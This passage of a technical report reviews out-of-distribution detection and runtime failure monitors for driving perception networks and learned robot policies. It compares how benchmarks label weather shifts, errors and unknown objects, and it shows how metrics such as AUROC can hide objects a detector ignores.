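$$\text{RDS}(x) = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{known}}}{d_{\text{known}} + d_{\text{unknown}}}$$

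where a high value means normal. As the weather changes, both averages move with it. On the damaged ImageNet sets, DART's AUROC was at least 9 points higher than that of any competitor.

This suggests that a system can handle the weather and still detect the dog. However, in the main tests, half the images in each batch were unknown. DART splits each batch into its two groups at a threshold, and a car may drive for hours without encountering anything that belongs in the second group. DART might then fill that group with ordinary but slightly odd frames.

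Training a network for one of these aims can also make it worse at the other. In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that driving segmentation networks trained to detect unknown objects became too uncertain about known objects that looked different, such as cars in unusual colours or pedestrians in unusual clothes. Networks trained to cope with new surroundings often missed unknown objects, sometimes doing worse than a network without that training. A developer who makes a network tolerant of rain therefore has to retest whether it detects unknown objects. Gao and colleagues improved both abilities by training on generated street scenes that combined changed conditions with unknown objects. This report later discusses how well generated weather can stand in for real weather.

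### Monitors on driving images

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan et al., 2025) presents a monitor that flags both kinds of shift and runs separately from the car's perception network. A large pretrained vision model turns each camera image into a feature vector, and a second model learns the probability density of these vectors on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from mostly German cities. The monitor flags images with low density.

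The table shows, for two of the vision models, the share of changed images the monitor accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images. A lower share is better under the "always anomalous" rule.

| Condition | Grounding DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 67% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% | 21% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 47% |
| Synthetic raindrops on the lens | 0% | 4% |
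| Real fog | 8% | 4% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |

For the real conditions, Keser and colleagues included clear-weather images from the same collection in both the training images and the normal test images, so the monitor couldn't succeed just by recognising which collection an image came from. It caught most fog, darkness and snow. The version with Grounding DINO caught all the synthetic drops on the lens but missed about a third of the real rain.

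The same study also tested older detectors on a segmentation network. GradNorm reached an AUROC of 98% on dense fog and 99% on raindrops, but only 45% on objects inserted into the scene. That makes it an excellent fog detector if fog is "always anomalous", but if fog is "always normal", it would wrongly rate almost every foggy street as more anomalous than a clear one. The energy score would look better under the second policy, at 49% on fog, but its low sensitivity to fog is not useful because it also scored 50%, no better than chance, on real obstacles lying on the road.

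A detector's behaviour can also change as the camera ages. *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* (2024), a study from Johannes Kepler University Linz, tested detectors under sensor degradation, lens contamination, bad weather and motion blur, and found weaknesses in all of them. Even changes to single pixels, like those that occur as a sensor ages, could noticeably alter their performance. If a dead pixel that hardly matters to a person shifts the detector's scores, the threshold developers set on a new camera may no longer give the false alarm rate they chose.

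### What each rule costs

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, argue for flagging changed conditions whatever the network's task is. An unusual noise pattern or a change in contrast can mean that the equipment is failing. Reporting this early makes sense because a slightly dirty lens may be opaque an hour later, and several perception networks may depend on the same camera.

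Flagging changed conditions reduces the time the automated system can operate. If it rains for a tenth of the driving time and every rainy frame triggers a handover to a human, the system is unavailable for that tenth, including all the rain it could have managed. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes a trade-off between the performance one accepts and the handling of OOD inputs.

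The filtering experiment by Keser and colleagues gives an idea of its size. They trained segmentation networks on Cityscapes, ran them on street scenes from India, and discarded the images that their monitor scored as least familiar. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes.

| Share of images kept | mIoU with a ResNet-50 |
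|---|---|
| 100% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 44.7% |
| 50% | 46.9% |
| 25% | 49.4% |

The monitor does find harder images, but discarding three quarters of the images raises mIoU by less than six points. Treating mIoU roughly as an average over images, the discarded ones would score about 42% and the kept ones 49%, so most of the discarded images were not much worse than the rest. In a separate test at the usual 95% threshold, the same monitor flagged practically every Indian image. That may be the right response to a country the system isn't approved for, but it doesn't help decide which of those images to trust.

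Treating changed conditions as always anomalous also requires deciding where normal conditions end. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) counts clear weather as normal and dense fog, heavy snow and heavy rain as OOD. Its main test excludes milder fog, snow and rain because they blur the boundary between normal and adverse conditions, but a car still has to drive in them. A single OOD flag also doesn't distinguish an object, such as a dog, from a change in the weather. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for distinguishing between shifts, even of the same general type, because their risks and remedies differ. A dirty lens needs cleaning, while fog may only require driving more slowly.

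Always treating changed conditions as normal avoids needless interruptions, but it assumes that the network still works well in those conditions. That assumption can be badly wrong, as accuracy was about 35% on the images OpenOOD added.

Counting only errors avoids both problems, since rain is then anomalous only when it causes the network to make a mistake. Viviers and colleagues object that each model then has its own criteria for rejecting data, even on the same dataset. Developers have to relabel the benchmark after every retraining, and monitors attached to different networks are tested against different labels. Luck also affects the labels, because a network may guess correctly on one nearly white frame in dense fog, making it count as normal, and then get the next one wrong. The rule still comes closest to the purpose of a safety monitor, which is to catch the network's errors, including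 those on ordinary inputs that even a perfect OOD detector can miss.

### Letting measured accuracy decide

A compromise is to apply the error rule to conditions instead of single images. Developers already state an operational design domain (ODD), and they can measure the network's accuracy in each condition it covers. The labels would then follow from two questions:

| Condition | Accuracy there | Label |
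|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Meets the requirement | Normal, so a flag is a false alarm |
| Inside the ODD | Falls short | Anomalous until the network improves |
| Outside the ODD | Any | Anomalous |

Conditions outside the ODD need a flag even if the network seems to perform well, because the safety argument doesn't cover them. Hodge and colleagues point out that a change in how people use an autonomous system can by itself move the system into a new operating domain.

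The miss rate has to be measured separately for each condition. Suppose the network misses 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 30% in heavy rain, and that 5% of the pedestrians in the test appear in heavy rain. The overall miss rate is 2.45%, which meets a limit of 3% even though the car shouldn't be driving in heavy rain.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains why statistical guarantees have the same problem. Conformal risk control uses calibration data to choose a threshold that keeps the expected loss, such as the share of pedestrians missed, below a target. But weather lasts for minutes, so the frames a car records in a storm are not a random sample of the mix of weather in the calibration data. The guaranteed limit on expected loss then rises by the largest possible loss times a measure of how much the two distributions differ. If the largest loss is 1 and the difference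 is 0.3, a guaranteed limit of 5% on the miss rate becomes 35%. Developers could give more weight to relevant calibration images, but the size of the difference would remain unknown. Calibrating separately for each kind of weather requires only a weather label for every image.

The proposal gives sensible results for the examples above. A developer who required 60% accuracy from an ImageNet classifier would have to label OpenOOD's added images as anomalous if they formed one group. If the sets were measured separately, the new photographs in ImageNet-V2 would probably meet the requirement, but the drawings would not. The Indian streets would be anomalous for a car approved only for Germany until the network met its requirement on them.

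It is harder to apply on the road, because the car has to identify which condition it is in. A clock and a rain sensor help, but they can't detect a smeared lens. The monitor of Keser and colleagues missed about a third of the real rain images. This would be harmless if the segmentation network could handle the missed images, but their filtering experiment didn't test that because it used the Indian scenes.

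Conditions also combine, so four levels of light, four of rain and three of lens dirt make 48 combinations, some of which will be rare in any recording. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites a fog study that measured its improvement in car detection on just 33 finely annotated real images. Developers could exclude combinations they haven't measured from the operational design domain, but this would cause more interruptions.

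A network still makes errors in conditions where its performance has been measured well. If it detects 99% of pedestrians in light rain and the requirement is 98%, light rain is normal and the monitor should raise no alarm in most of it. The 1% of pedestrians the network misses still need protection, and the weather label does not help find them.

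## Whether flagging unusual inputs catches the model's errors

A network can miss an ordinary-looking pedestrian in light rain, even though it was trained for that condition. The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector can catch therefore depends on how many of them occur on unusual inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how well unusual inputs match the network's errors and found the match poor enough to recommend a different test.

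### The scope of a model

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a network $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer. Every other input is out-of-model-scope (OMS). A runtime monitor, a component that rejects unsafe predictions during use, should ideally flag the OMS inputs and nothing else. Two networks trained on the same images make different mistakes, so each needs a different ideal monitor. The ideal OOD detector is the same for both, because it depends only on the training data.

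A perfect OOD detector therefore does the right thing in two of four cases:

| | The network is right | The network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution input | No flag, and none needed | No flag, so the error gets through |
| OOD input | False alarm | Flag, so the system can reject the error |

The pedestrian missed in light rain belongs in the top right cell, for errors on in-distribution inputs. If fog counts as OOD, a pedestrian whom the network detects in fog belongs in the bottom left cell, for correct outputs on OOD inputs. That cell is empty when all the OOD inputs show unknown classes, because the network cannot classify them correctly.

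The sizes of the cells follow from three numbers. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are OOD, $e_{\text{out}}$ the network's error rate on those and $e_{\text{in}}$ its error rate on the rest. For a perfect OOD detector,

$$\text{share of errors caught} = \frac{\pi\, e_{\text{out}}}{\pi\, e_{\text{out}} + (1-\pi)\, e_{\text{in}}}, \qquad \text{share of flags on errors} = e_{\text{out}}$$

Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images by increasing factors and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34, which was 93.7% on the original images. The last two columns below show the formulas' results for a test with equal numbers of original and brightened images, where the detector flags every brightened image.

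| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Errors caught | Flags on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

At factor 2, the perfect detector misses about a quarter of the errors, and four in five of its flags fall on images that the network classified correctly. It is also unclear whether the flagged images should count as OOD, since the network still gets most of them right. Guérin and colleagues argue that testing whether detectors catch errors avoids this question, because the labels and the network's predictions determine which answers are wrong.

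### Perfect detectors and real ones

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, as normal data. They paired each dataset with nine OOD sets: three datasets of new classes, three altered versions of the test images (brightened, blurred and pixelated) and three sets produced by adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to make the network fail. They tested two networks, a ResNet and a DenseNet, for a total of 54 combinations.

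They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using each image's true label, normal or OOD. On the 18 combinations with new classes, the detector's median recall of the network's errors was below 93%, and the errors it missed were all on normal images. Recall was lower for altered images and adversarial attacks, where the detector also flagged many correct predictions.

But the 93% depends heavily on the mix of normal and OOD images. If a network misclassifies 630 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and the OOD set is the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, then 94% of all errors are on OOD images. OOD images are much rarer on a road. If one frame in 100,000 shows an unknown object and the network makes some mistake on 1% of ordinary frames, a perfect OOD detector catches about one error in a thousand. Many of the other errors would be harmless, such as a box drawn slightly too large, so this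 count does not measure danger. Still, a benchmark with equal numbers of normal and OOD images greatly overstates the share of a car's errors that OOD detection could catch.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. Four were maximum softmax and energy, each with and without ReAct. The others were the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them. For each pair of monitors, they used a statistical test to check whether one consistently beat the other across the 54 combinations.

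Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall at finding the model's errors, but did not stand out at finding OOD images. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see on errors. A developer who chose a monitor from the OOD results could therefore pick one that is worse at catching errors.

These experiments used images 32 pixels wide and networks that were already several years old. For monitors that need a threshold, Guérin and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on the test, which a developer cannot do in advance. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found a similar reversal on ImageNet, so the change in rankings is not limited to small images.

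The aim of catching errors also suggests fitting a monitor only to the training images that the network classifies correctly. Developers usually fit it to all of them. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the features of those images often lay far from the rest of their class, which stretched the boxes of Outside-the-Box. Leaving such images out takes almost no extra work, and when Guérin and colleagues did so, the average recall of a simplified version rose slightly, from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%.

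### Predicting when a simulated car will leave the road

A classifier is right or wrong about each image, but a network that steers a car is harder to judge. A slightly wrong steering angle does no harm if the next one corrects it, and there is often no single right angle. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, therefore judged the whole car's driving in Udacity's simulator, counting a failure when the car hit something or left the road.

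Stocco and Calzana's monitor, SelfOracle, is an OOD detector that uses nothing from the steering network. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, trained on images of normal driving. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so the score is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. SelfOracle averages the score over the last few frames so that one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm. To set the threshold, Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution to the scores from normal driving and chose the value that a given share $\epsilon$ of normal scores should exceed.

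An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough, so they divided the recording around each failure into periods. At 10 to 12 frames a second, these were:

1. a detection window of 30 frames, about three seconds, in which an alarm counts as a correct prediction
2. a reaction period of 50 frames, more than four seconds, for a driver or backup system to act
3. the failure itself
4. a recovery period of 60 frames, which the test ignores

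An alarm in an ordinary 30-frame window, with no failure after it, counts as false.

The test had 72 simulations, with three steering networks on three tracks in eight conditions. One condition was normal, and the others were combinations of changing daylight, rain, snow and fog. The table gives the results for a variational autoencoder, one of the two best versions.

| | $\epsilon$ = 5% | $\epsilon$ = 1% |
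|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted | 77.0% | 55.9% |
| Normal conditions: windows with a false alarm | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Changed conditions: windows with a false alarm | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Changed conditions: alarms followed by a failure | 28.3% | 32.2% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% with a false alarm rate of 1%, but in its results the rate at that threshold is 4.6%.

SelfOracle's AUROC was 92.4%, but about seven in ten of its alarms in changed conditions were false alarms (bottom left of the two-by-two table), raised while the car was driving without trouble. Its predictions also got little worse when Stocco and Calzana extended the reaction period to about six seconds. They suspect this is because the tracks always looked somewhat anomalous. If so, SelfOracle may mostly be detecting bad weather, in which failures are more common, rather than the approach of a particular failure.

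The experiment could not show how many in-distribution errors SelfOracle misses, because the steering networks had been trained until they could drive several normal laps without failing. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) addresses this with 265 failures in the same simulator. Some occurred under extreme changes in light and weather, some in milder rain, fog and snow, and the rest in ordinary sunshine with faulty steering networks. These networks came from mutation testing, which deliberately introduces mistakes such as inadequate training.

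Grewal and colleagues compared SelfOracle with deep ensembles, sets of steering networks trained from different random starting weights. The more the networks disagree about the steering angle, the higher the ensemble's score. The table shows the share of failures predicted, averaged over alarms one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Cause of failure | SelfOracle | Ensemble of 10 | Ensemble of 50 |
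|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme light and weather | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Milder weather | 84% | 92% | 90% |
| Faulty network in sunshine | 57% | 95% | 93% |

SelfOracle did worse the more ordinary the conditions were. For faulty networks in sunshine, it predicted 82% of failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead. Perhaps the camera images became unusual only when the car was already drifting off the road. The 41% is probably the more relevant figure, because Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in which three seconds were enough to avoid a failure at the simulator's speed of 30 miles an hour. The ensemble of 10 still predicted 87% of failures three seconds ahead.

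The ensembles' advantage in sunshine may not carry over to a faulty network monitoring itself, which may be less able to detect its own mistakes. The ensembles consisted of well-trained networks and scored existing recordings of the faulty networks' drives, so they measured how much good networks disagree about the view from a badly driven car. The paper is also inconsistent about whether it counted false alarms in normal or changed conditions, which makes its precision figures hard to compare with SelfOracle's 28%. Computing time is less of a concern, since an ensemble of five needed 2.5 milliseconds per image and did almost as well as the larger ones.

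### Changes that matter to a robot's task

In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) distinguish a shift in the input distribution from the limits of one model's competence. Even without a shift, a model may do badly on rare inputs that its training set hardly covered.

Sinha and colleagues add that some errors don't affect the robot's performance. A delivery drone that fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed is less likely to collide with it than one that misses a nearby tree. They therefore argue that a monitor should estimate whether the robot as a whole will perform badly, and they note that it is often unclear what results on semantic OOD datasets imply for a robot in use.

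*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) defines OOD by how well the robot performs its task. Each attempt gets a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), such as 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one. New environments count as OOD only if the robot's expected score is worse there than in its training environments. A change in the colour of the walls is not OOD if the robot performs just as well.

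Their training method gives an upper limit $\bar{C}$ on the expected cost in the training environments, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. After $n$ attempts in new environments with an average cost of $C_{\text{new}}$, the detector declares them OOD if

$$C_{\text{new}} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}} - \bar{C} > 0$$

The square root allows for bad luck in a small number of attempts. Farid and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is at most $\delta + \delta'$. A matching test for whether the new environments are no worse than the old ones also has a limit on its error. If neither test succeeds, the result is "unknown".

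In one experiment, a robot arm learned to grasp mugs from 500 simulated ones, which gave $\bar{C} = 0.1$ with $\delta = 0.01$. A false alarm limit of 5% makes $\delta'$ 0.04. With three attempts, the square root is 0.73, so the detector raises an alarm only if the average cost exceeds 0.1 + 0.73 = 0.83, which requires all three grasps to fail. When the mugs were replaced with bowls, the detector flagged them as OOD after four attempts in simulation and three with a real arm. In a separate test with a simulated drone, maximum softmax and the largest logit did about as well as this detector on changes that affected flying, but they also raised alarms over changes that did not.

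Farid and colleagues' detector observes the outcome of each attempt, which makes a guarantee on missed shifts possible. Magesh and colleagues could offer no such guarantee for missed anomalies. Relying on outcomes is also the detector's main weakness, because a car can't wait for three collisions, even if a robot arm can safely drop three bowls. Near misses can help, as in the drone experiments, where the cost function rose gradually as the drone passed closer to an obstacle. But the method judges a group of environments after the fact, so it cannot warn about the dog in the current frame.

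### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

Many newer robots learn a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, by imitating human demonstrations. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested monitors for such policies on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They changed conditions such as block size in some runs, then sorted the runs by whether conditions had changed and whether the robot succeeded, which gives the same four groups as the two-by-two table.

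One existing OOD detector, which measures the distance from an observation to clusters of observations from successful runs, raised an alarm in 76% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues' monitor, FIPER, combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the recent observations are. For the second, the policy generates many possible action sequences for the same observation, and the score rises when they are widely scattered. Sequences that cluster around a few clear options are acceptable, because there may be several good ways to do a task.

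| When FIPER raises an alarm | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Either score is high | 100% | 5% |
| Both scores are high | 91% | 65% |
| Both are high, with a more cautious threshold | 72% | 84% |

Requiring uncertain actions as well as unfamiliar observations before raising an alarm removes most of the false alarms. The action score also did better on its own than the observation score, averaging 74% over the two kinds of run compared with 67%. But the version that caught 91% of failures still interrupted a third of the successful runs. Römer and colleagues also chose the length of the time window and the type of threshold based on results from these same five tasks, so performance on a new task could be worse.

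A second way to reduce false alarms is to examine each anomaly after detecting it. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, labelled robot recordings twice, once for anomalies and once for failures. Someone walking past in the background is only an anomaly, while a spilled cup is both. On a soldering task, their detector identified anomalies with an AUROC of 86.7%. When they relabelled the harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal observations that it correctly left unflagged fell by 23%.

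They then added a vision-language model, which compares the flagged image with the corresponding moment of a successful demonstration and judges whether the difference threatens the task. The combined system caught 85.8% of failures and correctly passed 74.8% of the other observations. This model only receives images that the anomaly detector has flagged, so it can't catch failures that look ordinary. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to press buttons in a particular order. If it gets the order wrong, every frame may still look like part of a successful run.

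### The case for keeping OOD tests

One argument for OOD detection is that nobody can list a system's future errors in advance. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show six ways a single policy failed to put a square on a peg. The square slipped out early or late, ended up tilted at various angles or never left the table. They argue that collecting examples of every failure is expensive and often impossible, and that a classifier trained on known failures may not recognise new ones. They therefore train their detector only on successful runs and treat failure as a kind of OOD input. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) takes the same approach, with a detector that raises an alarm when a surgical robot's behaviour deviates from successful runs.

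This makes more sense for such robots than for an image classifier. Their normal data consist of successful runs, so a failed run is unusual almost by definition. But an unusual run does not always fail. When Xu and colleagues gave a green towel to a robot that had learned to clean up spills with white and grey ones, the task could still succeed.

The reply is a good argument for building detectors without examples of failure, but it doesn't establish how to test them. Guérin and colleagues stress that OOD and OMS detection are ways of evaluating a monitor, and that the same monitor can be scored under both. A developer can fit a detector to normal data only and then count how many of the network's errors it catches. For unknown classes, counting errors needs no extra labels, since every answer the network gives is wrong.

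Viviers and colleagues raised a stronger objection, that error labels change with the network. Results are easier to compare across papers with OOD labels, which don't change. The objection matters less to a carmaker, who has a particular network to protect and can get new error labels by running each new version on the same labelled images.

An error-based test also covers only the errors in its labelled images. A monitor could do well on ordinary street scenes that contain no unknown animals and still miss every unknown animal it later encounters. For this reason, Guérin and colleagues recommend adding OOD images to error-based tests, but choosing those images raises the same difficulties as it does for OOD benchmarks.

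A monitor's overall recall also depends on the share of errors that come from unfamiliar inputs. In the CIFAR example, a monitor that caught all the unknown objects and none of the 630 errors on familiar ones would have a recall of 94%. In Grewal and colleagues' study, SelfOracle predicted an average of 79% of failures across the three sources of failure, but this average doesn't show how often it missed the failures of a faulty network driving in sunshine. Developers can make such gaps visible by reporting recall separately for errors on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, along with the false alarm rate for each.

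## Benchmarks for unknown objects in object detection

Recall on unfamiliar inputs is harder to measure when one frame contains several objects. A car's camera may show six cars, two pedestrians and a dog at once, so the frame as a whole is neither normal nor anomalous. An object detector draws boxes and gives each one a class and a confidence. If it never learned the class "dog", three things can happen:

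- It draws a box around the dog and calls it a pedestrian, and the OOD score accepts the label.
- It draws the same box, but the OOD score marks it as unknown.
- It draws no box.

Detectors often miss unknown objects entirely because they learn to treat everything outside their labelled classes as background. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that the rest of the system then has nothing to act on and no sign that anything is missing. Most OOD methods for object detectors only score boxes that the detector has already drawn, so they cannot recover a missed object. Image classifiers don't have this problem because they give an answer for every image.

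### The standard test

Most papers in this field use a benchmark that appeared in 2022 with VOS, a method that trains a detector on artificial outlier features. It has four steps:

1. Train an object detector on PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes, or on BDD100K, a set of road scenes with classes such as car and pedestrian.
2. Run it on test images from the same dataset and count every box as normal.
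3. Run it on images from COCO and OpenImages, two large general photo collections, chosen so that they supposedly show no known class. Count every box as an anomaly.
4. Compute AUROC and FPR95 from the OOD scores of all these boxes.

Known objects are the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of anomalous boxes wrongly accepted as known. Only boxes above a confidence threshold count, and developers usually choose the threshold that works best for detecting known objects.

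Recent results look strong. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) presents PLUM, a score that measures how far the features inside a box lie from those of the known classes. PLUM's AUROC is 95.1% on COCO and 97.5% on OpenImages with a detector trained on BDD100K, and 91.5% and 94.5% with one trained on PASCAL-VOC.

The test never uses the true positions of the unknown objects. In one example from *FindMeIfYouCan*, the detector misses the camels and mistakenly reports a car. An OOD score that flags the "car" gets full credit, even though the camels remain undetected.

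### How an ignored object leaves the score unchanged

Suppose a detector trained on road scenes draws five boxes around known objects, with unfamiliarity scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. It then runs on four images that each show one unknown object.

| Unknown object | Detector's box | Unfamiliarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | "Pedestrian" | 0.8 |
| Sheep | "Car" | 0.5 |
| Fallen tree | None | None |
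| Sofa | None | None |

The dog's score is higher than all five normal scores and the sheep's is higher than four of them, so nine of the ten pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 90%. The tree and the sofa do not count in the calculation. The AUROC would still be 90% if the test contained a hundred more fallen trees and the detector missed them all.

Missing more objects can even improve a detector's scores. If the detector also stopped drawing a box around the sheep, the car would lose its only indication that something was in the road, yet the AUROC would rise to 100% and FPR95 would fall from 50% to zero.

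This also makes it risky to compare methods that retrain the detector. Each retrained detector draws its own boxes, so the methods are scored on different sets of anomalies, and a method can improve its score by not drawing the difficult boxes.

### Counting the ignored objects

*FindMeIfYouCan* measured how often the standard test leaves out an image because the detector draws no box above its threshold. Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, drew no such box in 27% of images from OpenImages and 36% from COCO when trained on PASCAL-VOC, and in 59% and 45% when trained on BDD100K.

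The benchmark therefore adds metrics from open-set object detection, a neighbouring field that tries to find unknown objects as well as known ones. These metrics use the labelled positions of the unknown objects. A box matches an object if their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, is at least about 0.5. Of $N$ labelled unknown objects, let $T$ be the number that the system finds and marks as unknown, $M$ the number that it finds but assigns to a known class, and $I$ the number without a matching box. Then

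$$\text{unknown recall} = \frac{T}{N}, \qquad \text{nOSE} = \frac{M}{N}, \qquad \text{share ignored} = \frac{I}{N} = 1 - \frac{T}{N} - \frac{M}{N}$$

*FindMeIfYouCan* introduces the normalised open-set error (nOSE). Earlier work reported the raw count $M$, which depends on how many unknown objects a dataset contains. Unknown precision is the share of boxes marked as unknown that match a labelled unknown object. Average precision for unknowns combines precision and recall over all thresholds.

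In the example with the dog and the sheep, a threshold that accepts all five known objects gives an unknown recall of 25% and an nOSE of 25%, and half the unknown objects are ignored. If the detector no longer predicts a box for the sheep, recall stays at 25% and the ignored share rises to 75%, yet AUROC is 100%.

*FindMeIfYouCan* also sorts the unknown objects by how closely they resemble the known ones. For detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC, the "near" images show zebras, foxes, laptops and other objects that resemble the known horses, dogs and televisions. The "far" images show other unknown classes. The images for detectors trained on BDD100K form a "farther" group because they differ even more from the road scenes used in training. The six sets contain 7,767 images, which the researchers inspected by hand.

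The table shows results for the unmodified detectors on the COCO images, each using an OOD score that gave it the highest AUROC. The last column is approximate and is calculated from the two before it.

| Detector and training set | Unknown objects | AUROC | Marked as unknown | Given a known class | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL-VOC | Near | 87.4% | 26.1% | 14.3% | 60% |
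| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL-VOC | Far | 84.5% | 11.0% | 8.7% | 80% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | Farther | 96.6% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 95% |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | Farther | 99.1% | 25.0% | 0.2% | 75% |

Faster R-CNN has its highest AUROC, 96.6%, where it finds the fewest unknown objects. When trained on road scenes, it rarely draws a box around an unfamiliar object, but the few boxes it does draw are easy to recognise as wrong. Reading the AUROC as a detection rate would overstate the share of unknown objects it finds by a factor of more than 20.

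RT-DETR, a newer transformer-based detector, found six times as many objects. But its developers had pretrained it on COCO before training it on the BDD100K classes, so the "unknown" COCO objects were not new to it. It also used a confidence threshold of 0.25, and a lower threshold keeps more predicted boxes.

Near objects are easier to detect than far ones, because a detector trained on horses will probably also draw a box around a zebra. Near objects are also easier to mistake for a known class. The near and far results can be compared fairly directly because they come from the same detector. The farther group's results come from a detector trained on a different dataset, BDD100K, whose narrower set of classes may partly explain the low recall.

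Across all methods and datasets, the old metrics correlated with most of the new ones, with magnitudes between 0.56 and 0.70. AUROC therefore gives some indication of how well a method finds unknown objects, but not enough to replace recall. It did not correlate with unknown precision.

The new metrics need complete labels, because if the system correctly marks an unlabelled lamp as unknown, the lamp counts as a false detection. *FindMeIfYouCan* keeps AUROC and FPR95 for this reason.

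### Known objects in the unknown sets

The standard test also assumes that the COCO and OpenImages pictures show no known classes. *FindMeIfYouCan* found 106 images with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables and four with other known classes. Many of the tables had been missed because the labels covered only the food and cutlery on them.

*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 13% of the objects in the out-of-distribution test sets belong to known classes. It builds on a 2025 conference paper, *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*. YOLO is a family of fast object detectors.

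In a 2025 preprint, Wu, He and colleagues ran a detector covering more than 500 classes on the 1,852 OpenImages pictures and found 220 known objects in 104 of them, or under 6% of the pictures. These known objects made up 12.75% of the objects detected in the PASCAL-VOC test and 13.77% in the BDD100K test. Their share of detected objects is probably larger than their share of pictures because detectors are much more likely to draw boxes around known objects than around unknown ones.

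As in the image sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked, the benchmark counts every correctly accepted known object as a missed anomaly. Let $q$ be the share of "anomalous" boxes that show known objects, and $m$ the share of real anomalies that the score accepts. If the score accepts 95% of the known objects, as it does on normal images, then

$$\text{measured FPR95} = (1-q)\,m + 0.95\,q$$

With $q = 13\%$ and $m = 50\%$, the measured value is about 56%, six points too high. Wu and colleagues measured an increase of 5.6 points for BDD100K and 9.9 points for PASCAL-VOC. The PASCAL-VOC increase is larger than expected from the formula, perhaps because they removed whole images, including the other boxes in them.

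Conversely, some of the normal images contain unknown objects. Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the BDD100K test images and 8.7% of the PASCAL-VOC ones contain at least one. If the detector labels a camel as a horse and the OOD score flags it, the benchmark counts a false alarm. The threshold then has to be more lenient to keep 95% of the "normal" boxes, so more real anomalies go undetected.

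Because of these labelling errors, OOD scores understate detection performance, while the ignored objects make the whole system look better than it is. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out, and correcting only the labels would make the published results look even more reassuring.

Wu and colleagues built two cleaned sets of about 1,000 OpenImages pictures each, one with objects that resemble the known classes and one with less similar objects and plain backgrounds. They filtered the pictures with a detector and then checked them by hand. Every box predicted on these pictures should now be a real error, which removes the inflation of FPR95. But evaluation on the cleaned sets still counts only wrong boxes, not missing ones.

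They also recommend reporting results with and without unusual known objects, such as birds with rare shapes. Removing these objects lowered the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour score from 53.8% to 44.7%. The comparison helps explain why the score fails, but the result without these objects is a poor guide to how the score would perform in a car, which also has to recognise unusual pedestrians.

### Fewer wrong boxes or more objects found

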